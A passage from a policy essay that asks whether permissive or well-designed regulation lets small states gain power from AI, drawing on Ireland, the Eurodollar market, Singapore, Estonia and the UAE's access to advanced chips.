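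Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, concludes that regulation was the main reason London kept most of the Eurodollar business. Walter Wriston, who ran the American bank Citicorp, recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank of England left this dollar market alone even when it imposed controls on the pound. Britain could be this permissive partly because a collapse in dollar lending would have been America's problem as much as its own.

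American and other foreign banks soon opened London branches to join the market. Britain gained jobs, taxes and a financial centre that is still among the largest in the world, but much of the profit belonged to foreigners. The market also did not restore Britain's position as a great power. In the Suez crisis of 1956, a year after Midland's first deals, the United States refused to help Britain support the pound and so forced it to withdraw its troops from Egypt.

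The Eurodollar market may have had more effect on American policy. The United States phased out most of its limits on deposit interest in the 1980s, and the political scientist Michael Moran has argued that the offshore market helped undermine the old system of financial regulation. High inflation and competition from American money market funds also made the limits hard to sustain, so London's offshore market explains at most part of the change. This case comes closest to Shulman's prediction that a permissive jurisdiction makes a stricter one reconsider. But the change took about thirty years, and the United States remained the more powerful country throughout.

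### Ireland's 26% growth

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) announced that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015. An economy that really grew at that rate would double in three years. *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (CSO, 2016) acknowledged that such growth was unprecedented for a developed country.

Ireland had taxed company profits at 12.5% since 2003 and gave generous allowances to companies that brought in patents and similar assets. In 2015 several multinationals moved such assets to their Irish subsidiaries. Income from those assets then counted as Irish output, even when factories abroad made the goods. Aircraft leasing companies, which create few jobs, also registered more planes in Ireland, as Fox News (2016) noted. Consumer spending, which follows ordinary people's incomes more closely than output does, rose by 4.5%, according to TheJournal.ie.

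The figures were correct by international rules. Unlike GDP, gross national income (GNI) counts only what the country's residents earn:

GNI = GDP + income from abroad − income paid to foreigners.

In most countries GNI is close to GDP, but in Ireland it was only 79.7% of GDP in 2015, the CSO reported. Even GNI overstated the size of the Irish economy, because it included depreciation on leased aircraft and imported patents, as well as the profits of some companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland but belonged to foreign shareholders. The CSO therefore created modified GNI (GNI\*), which removes all three. Its *NIE 2016 FAQs* (2017) explains that the purpose was to exclude the effects of globalisation that distort the size of the Irish economy.

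The table uses the CSO's later estimates, in billions of euros and without an adjustment for inflation.

| | 2014 | 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | 35% |
| GNI* | 154.5 | 172.9 | 12% |

Ireland's GDP rose by €67.5 billion and its GNI* by €18.4 billion. So at most 27% of the extra output became income for Ireland, and some of that would have come anyway, because the country was recovering from a deep recession. That share is close to the one in the hypothetical AI haven discussed earlier, where the host kept a fifth of the output of foreign-owned machines.

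Ireland's score on Beckley's measure of power rose by about 80% in one year, though the country gained no significant number of soldiers, ships or factories.

Ireland still benefited from its tax policy. Its revenue from company tax rose from less than €5 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding one large payment from Apple. That payment shows how a larger power can respond. The European Commission ruled in 2016 that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages. The Irish government fought the ruling, but in 2024 the EU's highest court required it to collect €13 billion from the company. Ireland has also raised its rate for large companies to 15% under the global minimum tax.

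### Selling the right to make law

A government has the exclusive right to make law on its territory. The political economist Ronen Palan argues that states have learned to treat this right as a commercial asset, which he uses to explain tax havens, ship registers and similar businesses. A shipowner who registers in Liberia, for example, is in effect buying the use of Liberian law. Palan calls this the commercialisation of sovereignty. It suits small states because it doesn't require minerals, a large population or an army.

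Palan (2002), in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, traces tax havens to an older problem rather than to the high taxes and heavy regulation that followed the Second World War. Each state's law stopped at its border, while business increasingly crossed borders. Judges and officials had to decide where a company with offices in several countries was legally based. Once they allowed its legal home to differ from the place where it worked, a state could sell legal homes to companies that worked elsewhere. Delaware does the same within the United States, attracting companies from all over the country.

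The states that sell their laws successfully are mostly well run. Dainoff's *Outlaw Heaven* finds that tax havens tend to be stable and relatively wealthy, because banks and lawyers want a reliable partner. Liberia is an exception. Its ship register survived two civil wars, probably in part because Americans managed it.

Palan's account also suggests why this business brings so little power. Most of the seventy or so tax havens in his 2002 article served as booking centres for London, Tokyo and New York, where the actual work was done. Another small state can offer much the same law for a lower fee. That law is also valuable only while larger states recognise it. If American and European ports refused Liberian-flagged ships, owners would change flags within weeks.

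Some uses of AI would be easier for a haven to keep, such as the physical industry Shulman has in mind, because a factory or a power station can't move as quickly as a ship's registration. But a company that trains a model in a permissive country and sells it elsewhere is much more like a shipowner, because it depends on other governments to let the product in.

### Who gained power?

| Case | Who owned the business | Gain in income | Gain in power | Response of larger states |
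|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | Mostly residents | Large, much of it before independence | Great power for about a century | Copied its finances, restricted its trade, invaded |
| Britain | Mostly residents | Large | Leading power in the nineteenth century | Copied its industry and outgrew it |
| Netherlands and Switzerland without patents | Mostly residents | Clear in some industries | None visible | Germany threatened Switzerland with sanctions |
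| Panama and Liberia | Foreign shipowners | Fees | A voice in shipping rules | Accepted the flags, inspected the ships |
| London's Eurodollar market | British and foreign banks | Substantial | Little | The United States later loosened its own rules |
| Ireland | Foreign multinationals | Much smaller than GDP suggested | Little | The EU enforced its rules, and many states agreed a minimum tax |

Havens have often gained income, but have seldom gained power unless their own people owned the industry and the state could defend it. The Dutch and the British met both conditions and funded large navies with unusually heavy taxes. In the nineteenth century, Swiss and Dutch manufacturers owned their industries, but neither government could have coerced Germany.

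Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and historians write mostly about successes. The two havens that gained power also fit an explanation based on regulatory quality and state capacity much better than one based on permissiveness. A small state could still use permissive rules to build a domestically owned industry, as Switzerland did with Basel's chemical companies. It would then need to protect that industry from larger countries, and Switzerland's experience suggests that it might eventually have to accept their rules.

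## What do Singapore and Estonia show about well-designed rules?

Singapore and Estonia have the strongest reputations among today's small states for the kind of capable government that helped the Dutch Republic. Singapore ranks first on the World Bank's Regulatory Quality score, and Estonia offers nearly all its public services online. Neither is a regulatory haven of the kind Shulman imagined. Singapore permits a few things that other rich countries restrict, but it also controls many things that they don't, and EU law determines most of what Estonia may permit. Their record is therefore mostly evidence about regulatory quality.

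### Singapore's voluntary rules

Singapore has no general AI law, but its government publishes voluntary guidance for companies. The Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, asks a company to make particular people responsible for its AI systems, decide how closely humans should supervise them, look after its data and models, and explain to customers how it uses AI. The right amount of supervision depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. An online shop can let software recommend products without supervision, but a doctor should make the final decision about a diagnosis. Between these extremes, a person can watch and step in when necessary, like a driver using satellite navigation. The government added guidance on generative AI in 2024 and on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in January 2026.

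Companies can check their own systems with AI Verify, a free toolkit that Singapore's government released in 2022. It combines a checklist about the company's procedures with software tests, including one for whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others and one for how well it handles unexpected inputs. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, so a company can publish a poor result without breaking any rule. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models. In 2025 the government also paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI, to learn how to test complete products as well as the models inside them.

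Guidance is quick to revise, and a start-up doesn't need a lawyer to follow it, but nobody knows how many companies follow it. Binding law still applies wherever the government thinks the danger is serious. The health regulator approves medical AI as it approves other medical devices, and a 2024 law forbids realistic fakes of candidates during elections. Under a law against online falsehoods, any minister can also order a website to publish a correction or remove a statement. That power is a little like the health minister's letter in the earlier example of badly designed rules, though a company can appeal to the courts.

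### Copyright and sandboxes

Singapore's copyright law is more permissive. Since November 2021 it has allowed anyone to copy books, pictures and other works for "computational data analysis", which includes training an AI model. The exception covers commercial use, and copyright owners can't override it by contract. But developers must have lawful access to the work, so they can't bypass a paywall. They may share their copies only to let others verify the results or to collaborate on research.

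EU law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining, while American courts decide case by case whether AI training is "fair use". Singapore's rule therefore allows more than the EU's and is more predictable than America's. It shows that a law can be both permissive and well designed.

The exception is less useful in practice than it looks, because copyright law is territorial. It protects only copying done in Singapore, so a developer copying works in a Texas data centre can't rely on it. It also does not clearly protect a model that reproduces whole pages of a novel for its users. Five years after the law took effect, no leading developer had moved its largest training runs to Singapore.

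Singapore's sandboxes let companies try new services under supervision. The financial regulator opened one in 2016 and later added a faster version, which decides within 21 days on low-risk businesses such as insurance broking. In 2017 Parliament allowed the transport minister to exempt trials of driverless vehicles from ordinary traffic law for up to five years if the companies carried insurance and shared their data. The health ministry opened a sandbox for online doctors in 2018 and used what it learned to write a licensing scheme, which gave clinics more rules to follow but made clear what the law required of them.

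### Plans and money

Much of Singapore's AI policy is spending. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, puts public investment under the second National AI Strategy at over S$1 billion (about US$785 million). The strategy aims to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000. Spread over five years, the investment comes to roughly US$160 million a year, while the largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment.

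Singapore's 2026 budget announced "National AI Missions" in advanced manufacturing, finance, connectivity and healthcare, and a National AI Council to coordinate them. It also gave companies a 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year. At the 17% tax rate, a company that spends the full S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The deduction may persuade a small firm to try AI, but it is a subsidy that a country with poor regulations could also offer.

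Early results in the *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, show that about three in ten firms had adopted AI, and about seven in ten of those reported that their workers had become more productive. A separate ministry study found that firms using AI had higher revenue and employed more people. Well-run firms are probably quicker to adopt new technology, though, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Singaporeans have taken up AI much faster than their employers, with nearly two-thirds of working-age people using it.

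### The pause on data centres

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres. Data centres were using about 7% of its electricity by 2020, and the government had promised to limit carbon emissions. The government began accepting applications again in 2022, but approved only about 80 megawatts of capacity in the first round, choosing four bidders partly for their energy efficiency. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts on top of the roughly 1,400 Singapore already had.

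Three hundred megawatts would run about 200,000 advanced AI chips, as many as the American company xAI had at a single site in Memphis in 2025. Much of the business that Singapore turned away went to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper.

The pause may well have been good regulation, because Singapore had too little land and clean power for every applicant and chose the data centres that would use them best. But a haven of the kind Shulman describes has to approve enormous construction projects, and Singapore's highly competent regulators refused them for over two years. Better rules could not have removed the shortage of land. RSIS describes Singapore as an "AI launchpad" for foreign companies, with over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables. Being a launchpad is a realistic ambition for a city, but it leaves most of the physical growth to other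 countries.

### Where Singapore's growth came from

Singapore's economy has done very well out of AI. *Singapore raises 2026 growth forecast to 'around 6%'* (Oh, 2026) reports that the economy grew by 5.0% in 2025 and that the government now expects growth of around 6% in 2026. The central bank attributes about half of the 2025 growth to technology and expects technology to provide most of the growth in 2026, according to Business Today's *AI Boom To Keep Singapore Economy Firm Despite Oil And Tariff Risks* (2026). "Technology" here mainly means memory chips, servers and other hardware that the rest of the world is buying to build data centres.

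The sector figures are consistent with this. The table shows how many percentage points each sector added to growth. The 2025 figures come from the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Economic Survey of Singapore 2025* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Economic Survey of Singapore First Quarter 2026* (2026).

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.4 | 2.1 |
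| Wholesale trade | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Total growth | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Manufacturing and wholesale trade account for less than 40% of Singapore's economy but more than half its growth, and for most of the acceleration in 2026. Some of that growth is unrelated to AI, since Singapore's factories also make medicines and aircraft parts. But electronics output rose by 12.7% in 2025, and in the last quarter the segment that makes servers grew by 72%.

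AI regulation, including AI Verify and the copyright exception, can't explain why Singapore has chip factories. American semiconductor companies began opening plants there in the late 1960s, and the government has courted them ever since with industrial land, tax incentives and trained engineers. Good regulation in the broad sense probably helped, because a chipmaker that spends billions on a factory wants honest courts and a reliable power supply.

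If good AI rules were raising growth, they should also have made ordinary businesses more productive. In the last quarter of 2025, output per hour rose by 8.8% in the Singaporean sectors that sell mainly abroad, but didn't rise in those that serve the domestic market, such as shops, restaurants and construction. One quarter is a short period, and a restaurant has fewer uses for AI than a bank, but the pattern looks much more like an export boom than an economy transformed by its own use of AI.

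Software rules and financial sandboxes should matter most in finance, information and communications, which together added 0.9 percentage points to Singapore's growth in 2025. Even if AI policy caused all of that, and Singapore therefore grew 0.9 points faster than the United States every year, it would need more than 200 years to reach 13% of American output.

Singapore's national income is also lower than its GDP. In 2025 it paid S$420 billion in profits, interest and other income to foreigners and received S$287 billion from abroad. Its gross national income was therefore S$656 billion, or 83% of GDP. The gap is much smaller than Ireland's, partly because Singapore has large overseas investments of its own.

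The boom could easily fade. According to Oh, the government expects growth to fall to between 2.5% and 4.5% in 2027 as new investment in AI slows. The head of the central bank has warned that global growth could weaken sharply if investors pull back, as the South China Morning Post's *Singapore growth to hold firm but AI boom a 'major uncertainty'* (2026) reported. Singapore's rules will presumably be as good in 2027 as they are now, so the forecast implies that most of the change in growth comes from foreign demand.

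### How Estonia's digital state works

Estonia built its system almost from scratch after regaining independence in 1991. Every resident has an identity number and a card with a chip that holds two secret keys, each with its own PIN. One key proves who the holder is, and the other signs documents. A law passed in 2000 made a digital signature as binding as one on paper.

The other main part is X-Road, which has carried data between government databases since 2001. It works like this:

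1. Each agency keeps its own database and connects it to the internet through a special server.
2. When the benefits office needs a fact from the population register, its server signs and encrypts a request and sends it directly to the register's server.
3. The register's server checks the signature and whether the benefits office has permission to see that kind of data, and then replies.
4. Both servers record the exchange, and for many databases people can look up who has viewed their records.

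No central computer holds everything, so a thief who broke into one agency wouldn't get the records of all the others. People also don't have to tell the state the same thing twice. When a baby is born, the benefits office learns of it through X-Road and offers the parents their payments before they apply.

A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. In 2017 researchers found a fault in the chips of Estonia's ID cards that might have let an attacker calculate the secret keys of about 760,000 cards, equal to more than half the country's population. The government suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards online. Doing this within a few months took considerable state capacity, but a country that used paper forms would not have had the problem.

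Estonian agencies use AI mostly for routine tasks. The farm payments agency analyses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their subsidised meadows, so it doesn't have to send inspectors. The unemployment office uses a model to predict who will need the most help finding work. Bürokratt, a network of chatbots, is supposed to let people deal with many agencies in one conversation. In 2019 the press reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, but the justice ministry later denied this.

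The most ambitious part of Estonia's approach is AI Leap, a programme that in September 2025 began giving about 20,000 upper secondary pupils access to chatbots and training their teachers to use them. It is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s. Many Estonians credit Tiger Leap with preparing the founders and engineers of companies such as Skype and Bolt. However, AI Leap relies on American models, so Estonia controls how its schools use the technology but not the technology itself.

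### Hammond's case for Estonia

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers Estonia a model of government for the age of AGI. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, he calls its system "government-as-API". An API is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, such as a request to a weather service for tomorrow's temperature. Estonia's X-Road lets software request a fact or a decision from a government agency in much the same way.

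Hammond worries that AI will cause "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. In computing, such an attack floods a server with more requests than it can answer. If AI could write a plausible planning objection in seconds, a council that reads each one by hand might receive more in a week than it used to in a year. AI also makes it easier to find trading partners, agree terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Hammond thinks this could push people towards private alternatives to some state functions. A government that software can deal with directly might keep up, and digital signatures would at least show how many different people had sent the objections.

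This argument about state capacity seems strong for decisions that follow automatically from the facts, such as whether a family qualifies for child benefit. It is weaker where an official has to use judgement. A court can receive claims instantly and still take a year to hear them, unless the country lets AI decide them. Hammond also discusses what happens when AI lets states enforce existing laws almost perfectly, which could be unpleasant where legislators had assumed that the police would overlook most minor offences. A state with Estonia's records would be unusually well placed to enforce laws this way.

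Larger countries could also copy the model. Estonia could build it more easily because it had few old computer systems to replace and few people to enrol. But India has since given digital identities to more than a billion people, and its instant payment system handles billions of transactions a month. If governments whose services software can use do have an advantage in the age of AI, small states may gain it first, but they won't be able to stop larger countries from gaining it too.

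### Estonia's growth

Estonia's economy shrank in 2023, at one point by 5.5% compared with a year earlier, and stagnated or shrank in 2024, according to Daily Baltic's *Analysts expect Estonia’s economic growth to continue* (2026). Growth returned in 2025 and reached 3.2% in the third quarter of 2026. *Темп роста экономики Эстонии* (2026), from the Tallinn Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported an earlier estimate of 2.2% for that quarter, already well above the eurozone's 1.3%.

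Factors outside digital policy largely caused both the slump and the recovery. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy prices soared, Estonian factories lost cheap Russian materials, and interest rates rose. Demand also weakened in Finland and Sweden, two of Estonia's main customers. Investment, including defence spending, has helped the economy recover, though exports grew by only 1.7%, according to an analyst at the Estonian bank LHV quoted in Daily Baltic's *Estonia’s economy regains footing, but risks remain* (2026). Output in information and communications rose by 5.1%, but Daily Baltic's *Estonia’s economy grows 3.2% in third quarter* (2026) lists much larger rises in transport and in professional and technical services.

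Estonia might have done even worse without its digital state, so the slump alone doesn't show that good government is useless. Lithuania offers a better comparison. Its digital government is less famous, but it follows the same EU law and suffered much the same energy shock. In 2024 it grew by more than 2% while Estonia's economy shrank slightly. Lithuania has also gained more ground since 2000. Adjusted for prices, Estonian output per head rose from a little over 40% of the EU average in 2000 to about 80% in 2024, while Lithuania's started slightly lower and is now closer to 90%. Both countries have done very well, and joining the EU's market probably explains more of their growth than X-Road does.

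The Estonian government has long claimed that digital signatures alone save the equivalent of 2% of GDP a year. Even if that is right, the saving is a one-time rise in the level of output. Once everyone signs digitally, it continues but stops adding to growth.

### What EU membership leaves to Estonia

Estonia can't decide for itself what AI companies may do, because the EU's AI Act and the GDPR apply there as they do in Germany. Its government can't approve an AI system that the Act forbids or exempt a local company from the Act's requirements for medical or hiring software. Ireland has a special treaty right to stay out of some of the Act's provisions on policing, but Estonia does not.

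Estonia still controls much of how the EU AI Act is administered within its borders. It can process applications quickly, run a regulatory sandbox within the Act's limits, and decide how its own agencies use AI. Military AI falls outside the Act. Estonia also sets its own company taxes, and taxes profits only when owners take them out of the business. If an AI company chooses Estonia over Germany, the reason is therefore likely to be better administration or lower taxes rather than looser AI rules. This makes Estonia a cleaner test of regulatory quality than Singapore, and so far it has attracted far less AI investment.

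EU membership gives Estonia a small say in rules that cover 450 million people. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of the population. Estonia is one of 27 members and has about 0.3% of the population.

### Would regulation have to be the cause?

Taiwan is growing more than twice as fast as Singapore. Its statistics agency expects the economy to grow 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate in nearly half a century (News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026)). The Asian Development Bank credited a surge in AI-related exports when it raised its forecast in September (Focus Taiwan's *AI boom prompts ADB to lift Taiwan growth outlook to 11%* (2026)). A Taiwanese research institute found that the gains were concentrated among suppliers to the AI industry (EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026)).

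Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and many of its AI servers, but it did not gain this position by regulating AI well. Its legislature passed a general AI law, mostly a statement of principles, in December 2025, when the AI boom was already under way. Taiwan ranks below Singapore on the World Bank's Regulatory Quality score.

| | Forecast or latest growth in 2026 | Role in AI hardware | Freedom to set AI rules |
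|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 13.3% | Makes most advanced chips and many servers | Wide |
| Singapore | Around 6% | Makes memory, older kinds of chip and chipmaking equipment | Wide |
| Estonia | 3.2% (third quarter) | Very little | Narrow |

The three economies' growth rates follow their roles in the hardware industry, not the quality of their AI rules. Three cases are weak evidence, and the economies differ in many other ways. But anyone who thinks regulation is the main cause of Singapore's growth has to explain why Taiwan is growing faster without the same regulatory advantage.

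If regulation caused Singapore's growth, growth should have risen after the rules changed. Singapore had its governance framework, sandboxes and copyright exception in place by the end of 2021, yet its economy grew by only 1.5% in 2023. Growth picked up when global chip demand rose. The gains should also appear in hospitals, transport, law and other fields where rules determine whether anyone can use AI. Companies should also be launching products in Singapore years before they can in similar cities such as London or Boston. There are individual examples of early approval, but nobody has shown that they together account for a noticeable share of GDP.

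Regulation may still matter over several decades. Taiwan and Singapore protected investors and trained engineers long before anyone needed AI chips, and a badly run state would have struggled to build either country's industry. On this view, good government made it possible to benefit from the boom, while the size of the benefit depended on what each country happened to make. This is plausible and fits the research on institutions. It also means that a small state that improved its AI rules today might wait twenty years for the result.

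### What each state gained

| | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Higher output per head than the United States; a large AI export boom | About 80% of the EU average; several recent years without growth |
| Investment | Billions of dollars from foreign cloud companies; new AI research laboratories | Successful start-ups; much less investment in AI infrastructure |
| Standards | Neighbours follow its AI guidance | Other governments use its data exchange |
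| Security | Good relations with rival powers | NATO's cyber defence centre |

Singapore has attracted far more foreign money than Estonia. RSIS reports that Amazon's cloud business is investing an additional S$12 billion there by 2028, and that Google has committed over US$850 million. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also opened research laboratories there. Estonia's most original way of attracting business is e-Residency, which since 2014 has let foreigners obtain an Estonian digital identity and run an EU company from abroad. More than 100,000 people have signed up. In Palan's terms, Estonia is selling the use of its law, much as Liberia sells the use of its flag, and the companies likewise do most of their work elsewhere. The programme brings in well under 1% of GDP.

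Both countries influence international standards. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has members as large as Indonesia, published a guide to AI governance with the same four parts as Singapore's framework. Singapore and Rwanda also produced an *AI Playbook for Small States*, a collection of other small countries' strategies. In 2025 more than a hundred experts from countries including China and the United States agreed on the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of priorities for AI safety research.

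These documents are influential partly because they require little of governments. The ASEAN guide is voluntary, and the *Singapore Consensus* covers only technical research. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* points out that the Consensus leaves out policy, and argues that this limits what it can achieve because people's politics and culture affect what they count as safe. Singapore can bring American and Chinese scientists together on questions that require no concessions from their governments. It has not persuaded either government to change a law it wanted to keep, as influence in Dahl's sense requires.

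Estonia has exported its X-Road software to Finland and Iceland, and the three countries now develop it together. In 2018 the EU adopted a version of Estonia's principle that governments shouldn't ask for the same information twice. This comes closer to changing how larger states behave, although they copied Estonia because its system saved them trouble, not because they feared Estonia would outgrow them.

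Neither state has become secure through its AI or digital policy. Singapore hosts American and Chinese technology companies and tries to be useful to both countries, a strategy that depends on neither forcing it to choose. RSIS quotes an AI developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Good domestic rules do not protect a state from losing access to those models.

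Estonia learned in 2007 how exposed a digital state can be, when attackers flooded its government, banks and newspapers with internet traffic for several weeks during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. NATO opened its cyber defence centre in Tallinn the following year, and lawyers working with the centre later wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyberattacks. Estonia also keeps copies of its most important databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep functioning if an enemy occupied its territory. It relies on its NATO allies and a defence budget of more than 5% of GDP to prevent an occupation.

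## What does the United Arab Emirates show about becoming an AI haven?

Shulman named the UAE when he described a state that would allow the construction America refused. Unlike Singapore and Estonia, it has empty desert, its own oil and gas, and freedom to write whatever AI rules it likes. Since May 2025 it has been building one of the largest AI data centre projects outside the United States, which makes it the closest thing to a real-world test of Shulman's idea.

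### What the UAE offers

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. Foreign companies have long set up in its free zones, more than forty areas with their own licensing offices and tax concessions. Two of them are financial free zones, which a 2004 constitutional amendment allowed to opt out of federal civil and commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre wrote its own laws in English and hired judges from Britain, Singapore and other common-law countries. Abu Dhabi's equivalent applies English common law. A foreign bank can therefore litigate a contract dispute much as it would in London, although federal criminal law still applies in both zones.

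In Palan's terms, the UAE is selling law that investors already trust because it came from elsewhere. This mainly improves the quality of its regulation. The UAE has no general AI law, but in 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre added a rule requiring companies to tell people when software processes their personal data autonomously.

The UAE's permissiveness is easier to see in its treatment of driverless cars. Since 2019 the federal cabinet has been able to license trials of technology that no existing law covers. In November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide and the American company Uber began carrying paying passengers in Abu Dhabi with nobody at the wheel. This put the UAE ahead of Europe, where neither London nor Paris had such a service, but it was still behind the United States and China, the two powers it would have to outgrow. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public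 in Phoenix in 2020, and Baidu had followed in Wuhan in 2022.

The government also wants to make laws faster. In April 2025 the cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which links each law to court judgments and data on public services and uses AI to propose amendments. The government expects this to cut the time needed to make a law by up to 70%. That may be achievable, because drafting is a large part of the work when rulers don't need to win a vote in an elected parliament. But they could also repeal a good law within weeks, so someone financing a power station for thirty years might prefer a country where laws change more slowly. The state also restricts speech, and people have gone to prison for criticising it online.

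Money is probably a bigger attraction than any of these rules. The AI company G42 builds data centres and sells cloud computing. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both, so a very small group of people can commit billions of dollars.

The UAE has plentiful energy, but its AI plans are large even by Emirati standards. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the planned campus could, at full capacity, use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. That is nearly the output of the UAE's four nuclear reactors.

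### How the UAE got its chips

The UAE can supply land, power and money, but the United States decides who may buy the most advanced chips. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls in 2023 while supporting a partnership between Microsoft and G42, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recounts. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat, after G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. In January 2025, a new American rule sorted countries into three tiers. The UAE was in the middle tier, with a cap on how many chips it could import, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee.

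The Trump administration abandoned that rule on 13 May 2025. Two days later the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites American media reports that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

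The United States attached conditions, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips* reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to match any capacity the company built at home with equal capacity in the United States.

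Even so, the first export approvals reportedly went to companies other than G42. In October 2025 G42 was still arguing that its security was good enough for it to own such chips (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). The following month the Commerce Department cleared it to buy 35,000 GB300-class systems from Nvidia and run them under a compliance scheme the department had approved. By February 2026 G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its computers. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* counts this as the second of three concessions, after the break with Huawei and before support in the war with Iran.

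On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes India, South Korea and many European states. This made it easier to export drones, satellites and some military equipment there. The department did not free the trade in AI chips, however. It kept the licence requirement for everyone in the UAE except approved buyers:

| Buyer | Access to advanced chips |
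|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence or new approval needed |

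G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. The rule doesn't define the phrase, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### Did regulation or alliance win the chips?

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the department's reasons. The department first cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, then the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Next it cites trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It turns to regulation last, praising the UAE's system for controlling what happens to sensitive goods after they arrive. It doesn't mention free zones, quick permits, driverless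 cars or anything else about how companies may use AI.

Emirati officials put more weight on complying with export controls. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, said the decision reflected confidence in the country's compliance framework. G42 likewise credits years of work with successive American governments. They have a point, because the United States would be unlikely to send its best chips to a country that let them leak to China. But these rules restrict trade, so they don't show that permissive regulation helps a country get chips.

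Good regulation also doesn't explain why the UAE got better terms than other countries. In January 2025 the American tier system capped chip sales to Singapore and Estonia too, although Singapore had the highest Regulatory Quality score in the world. In November 2025 G42 and Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, received permission on the same day for the same number of chips.

The war can't explain the early decisions either, because it began in February 2026, nine months after the two governments announced the campus. Investment and the American wish to keep the Gulf from buying Chinese technology are likelier reasons for the 2025 deal. The war does help explain the upgrade in July. Reuters tied that decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran (Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), and TNW relays a Wall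 Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting started. In the fourteen months between the announcement and the upgrade, the UAE gained much greater access to chips with little change to its own AI rules. It seems to have won that access through alliance and money, though competent export controls were also required.

Critics suspect that private deals also helped the UAE. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital dollar issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had also bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt", and she and other Democrats demanded hearings. CNBC's report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026),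 notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced it. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had rejected a similar suggestion in February, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has established any wrongdoing, but if private deals did help, another well-regulated small state would find it even harder to repeat the UAE's success.

### The Iranian strikes

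Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE before dawn on 1 March 2026, starting fires and knocking out banking apps. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Cloud companies divide each region into several "availability zones", separate groups of buildings, so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. This protects against accidents, but an attacker can aim at more than one zone. In April the damage in Bahrain spread to a second zone and took the whole region offline.

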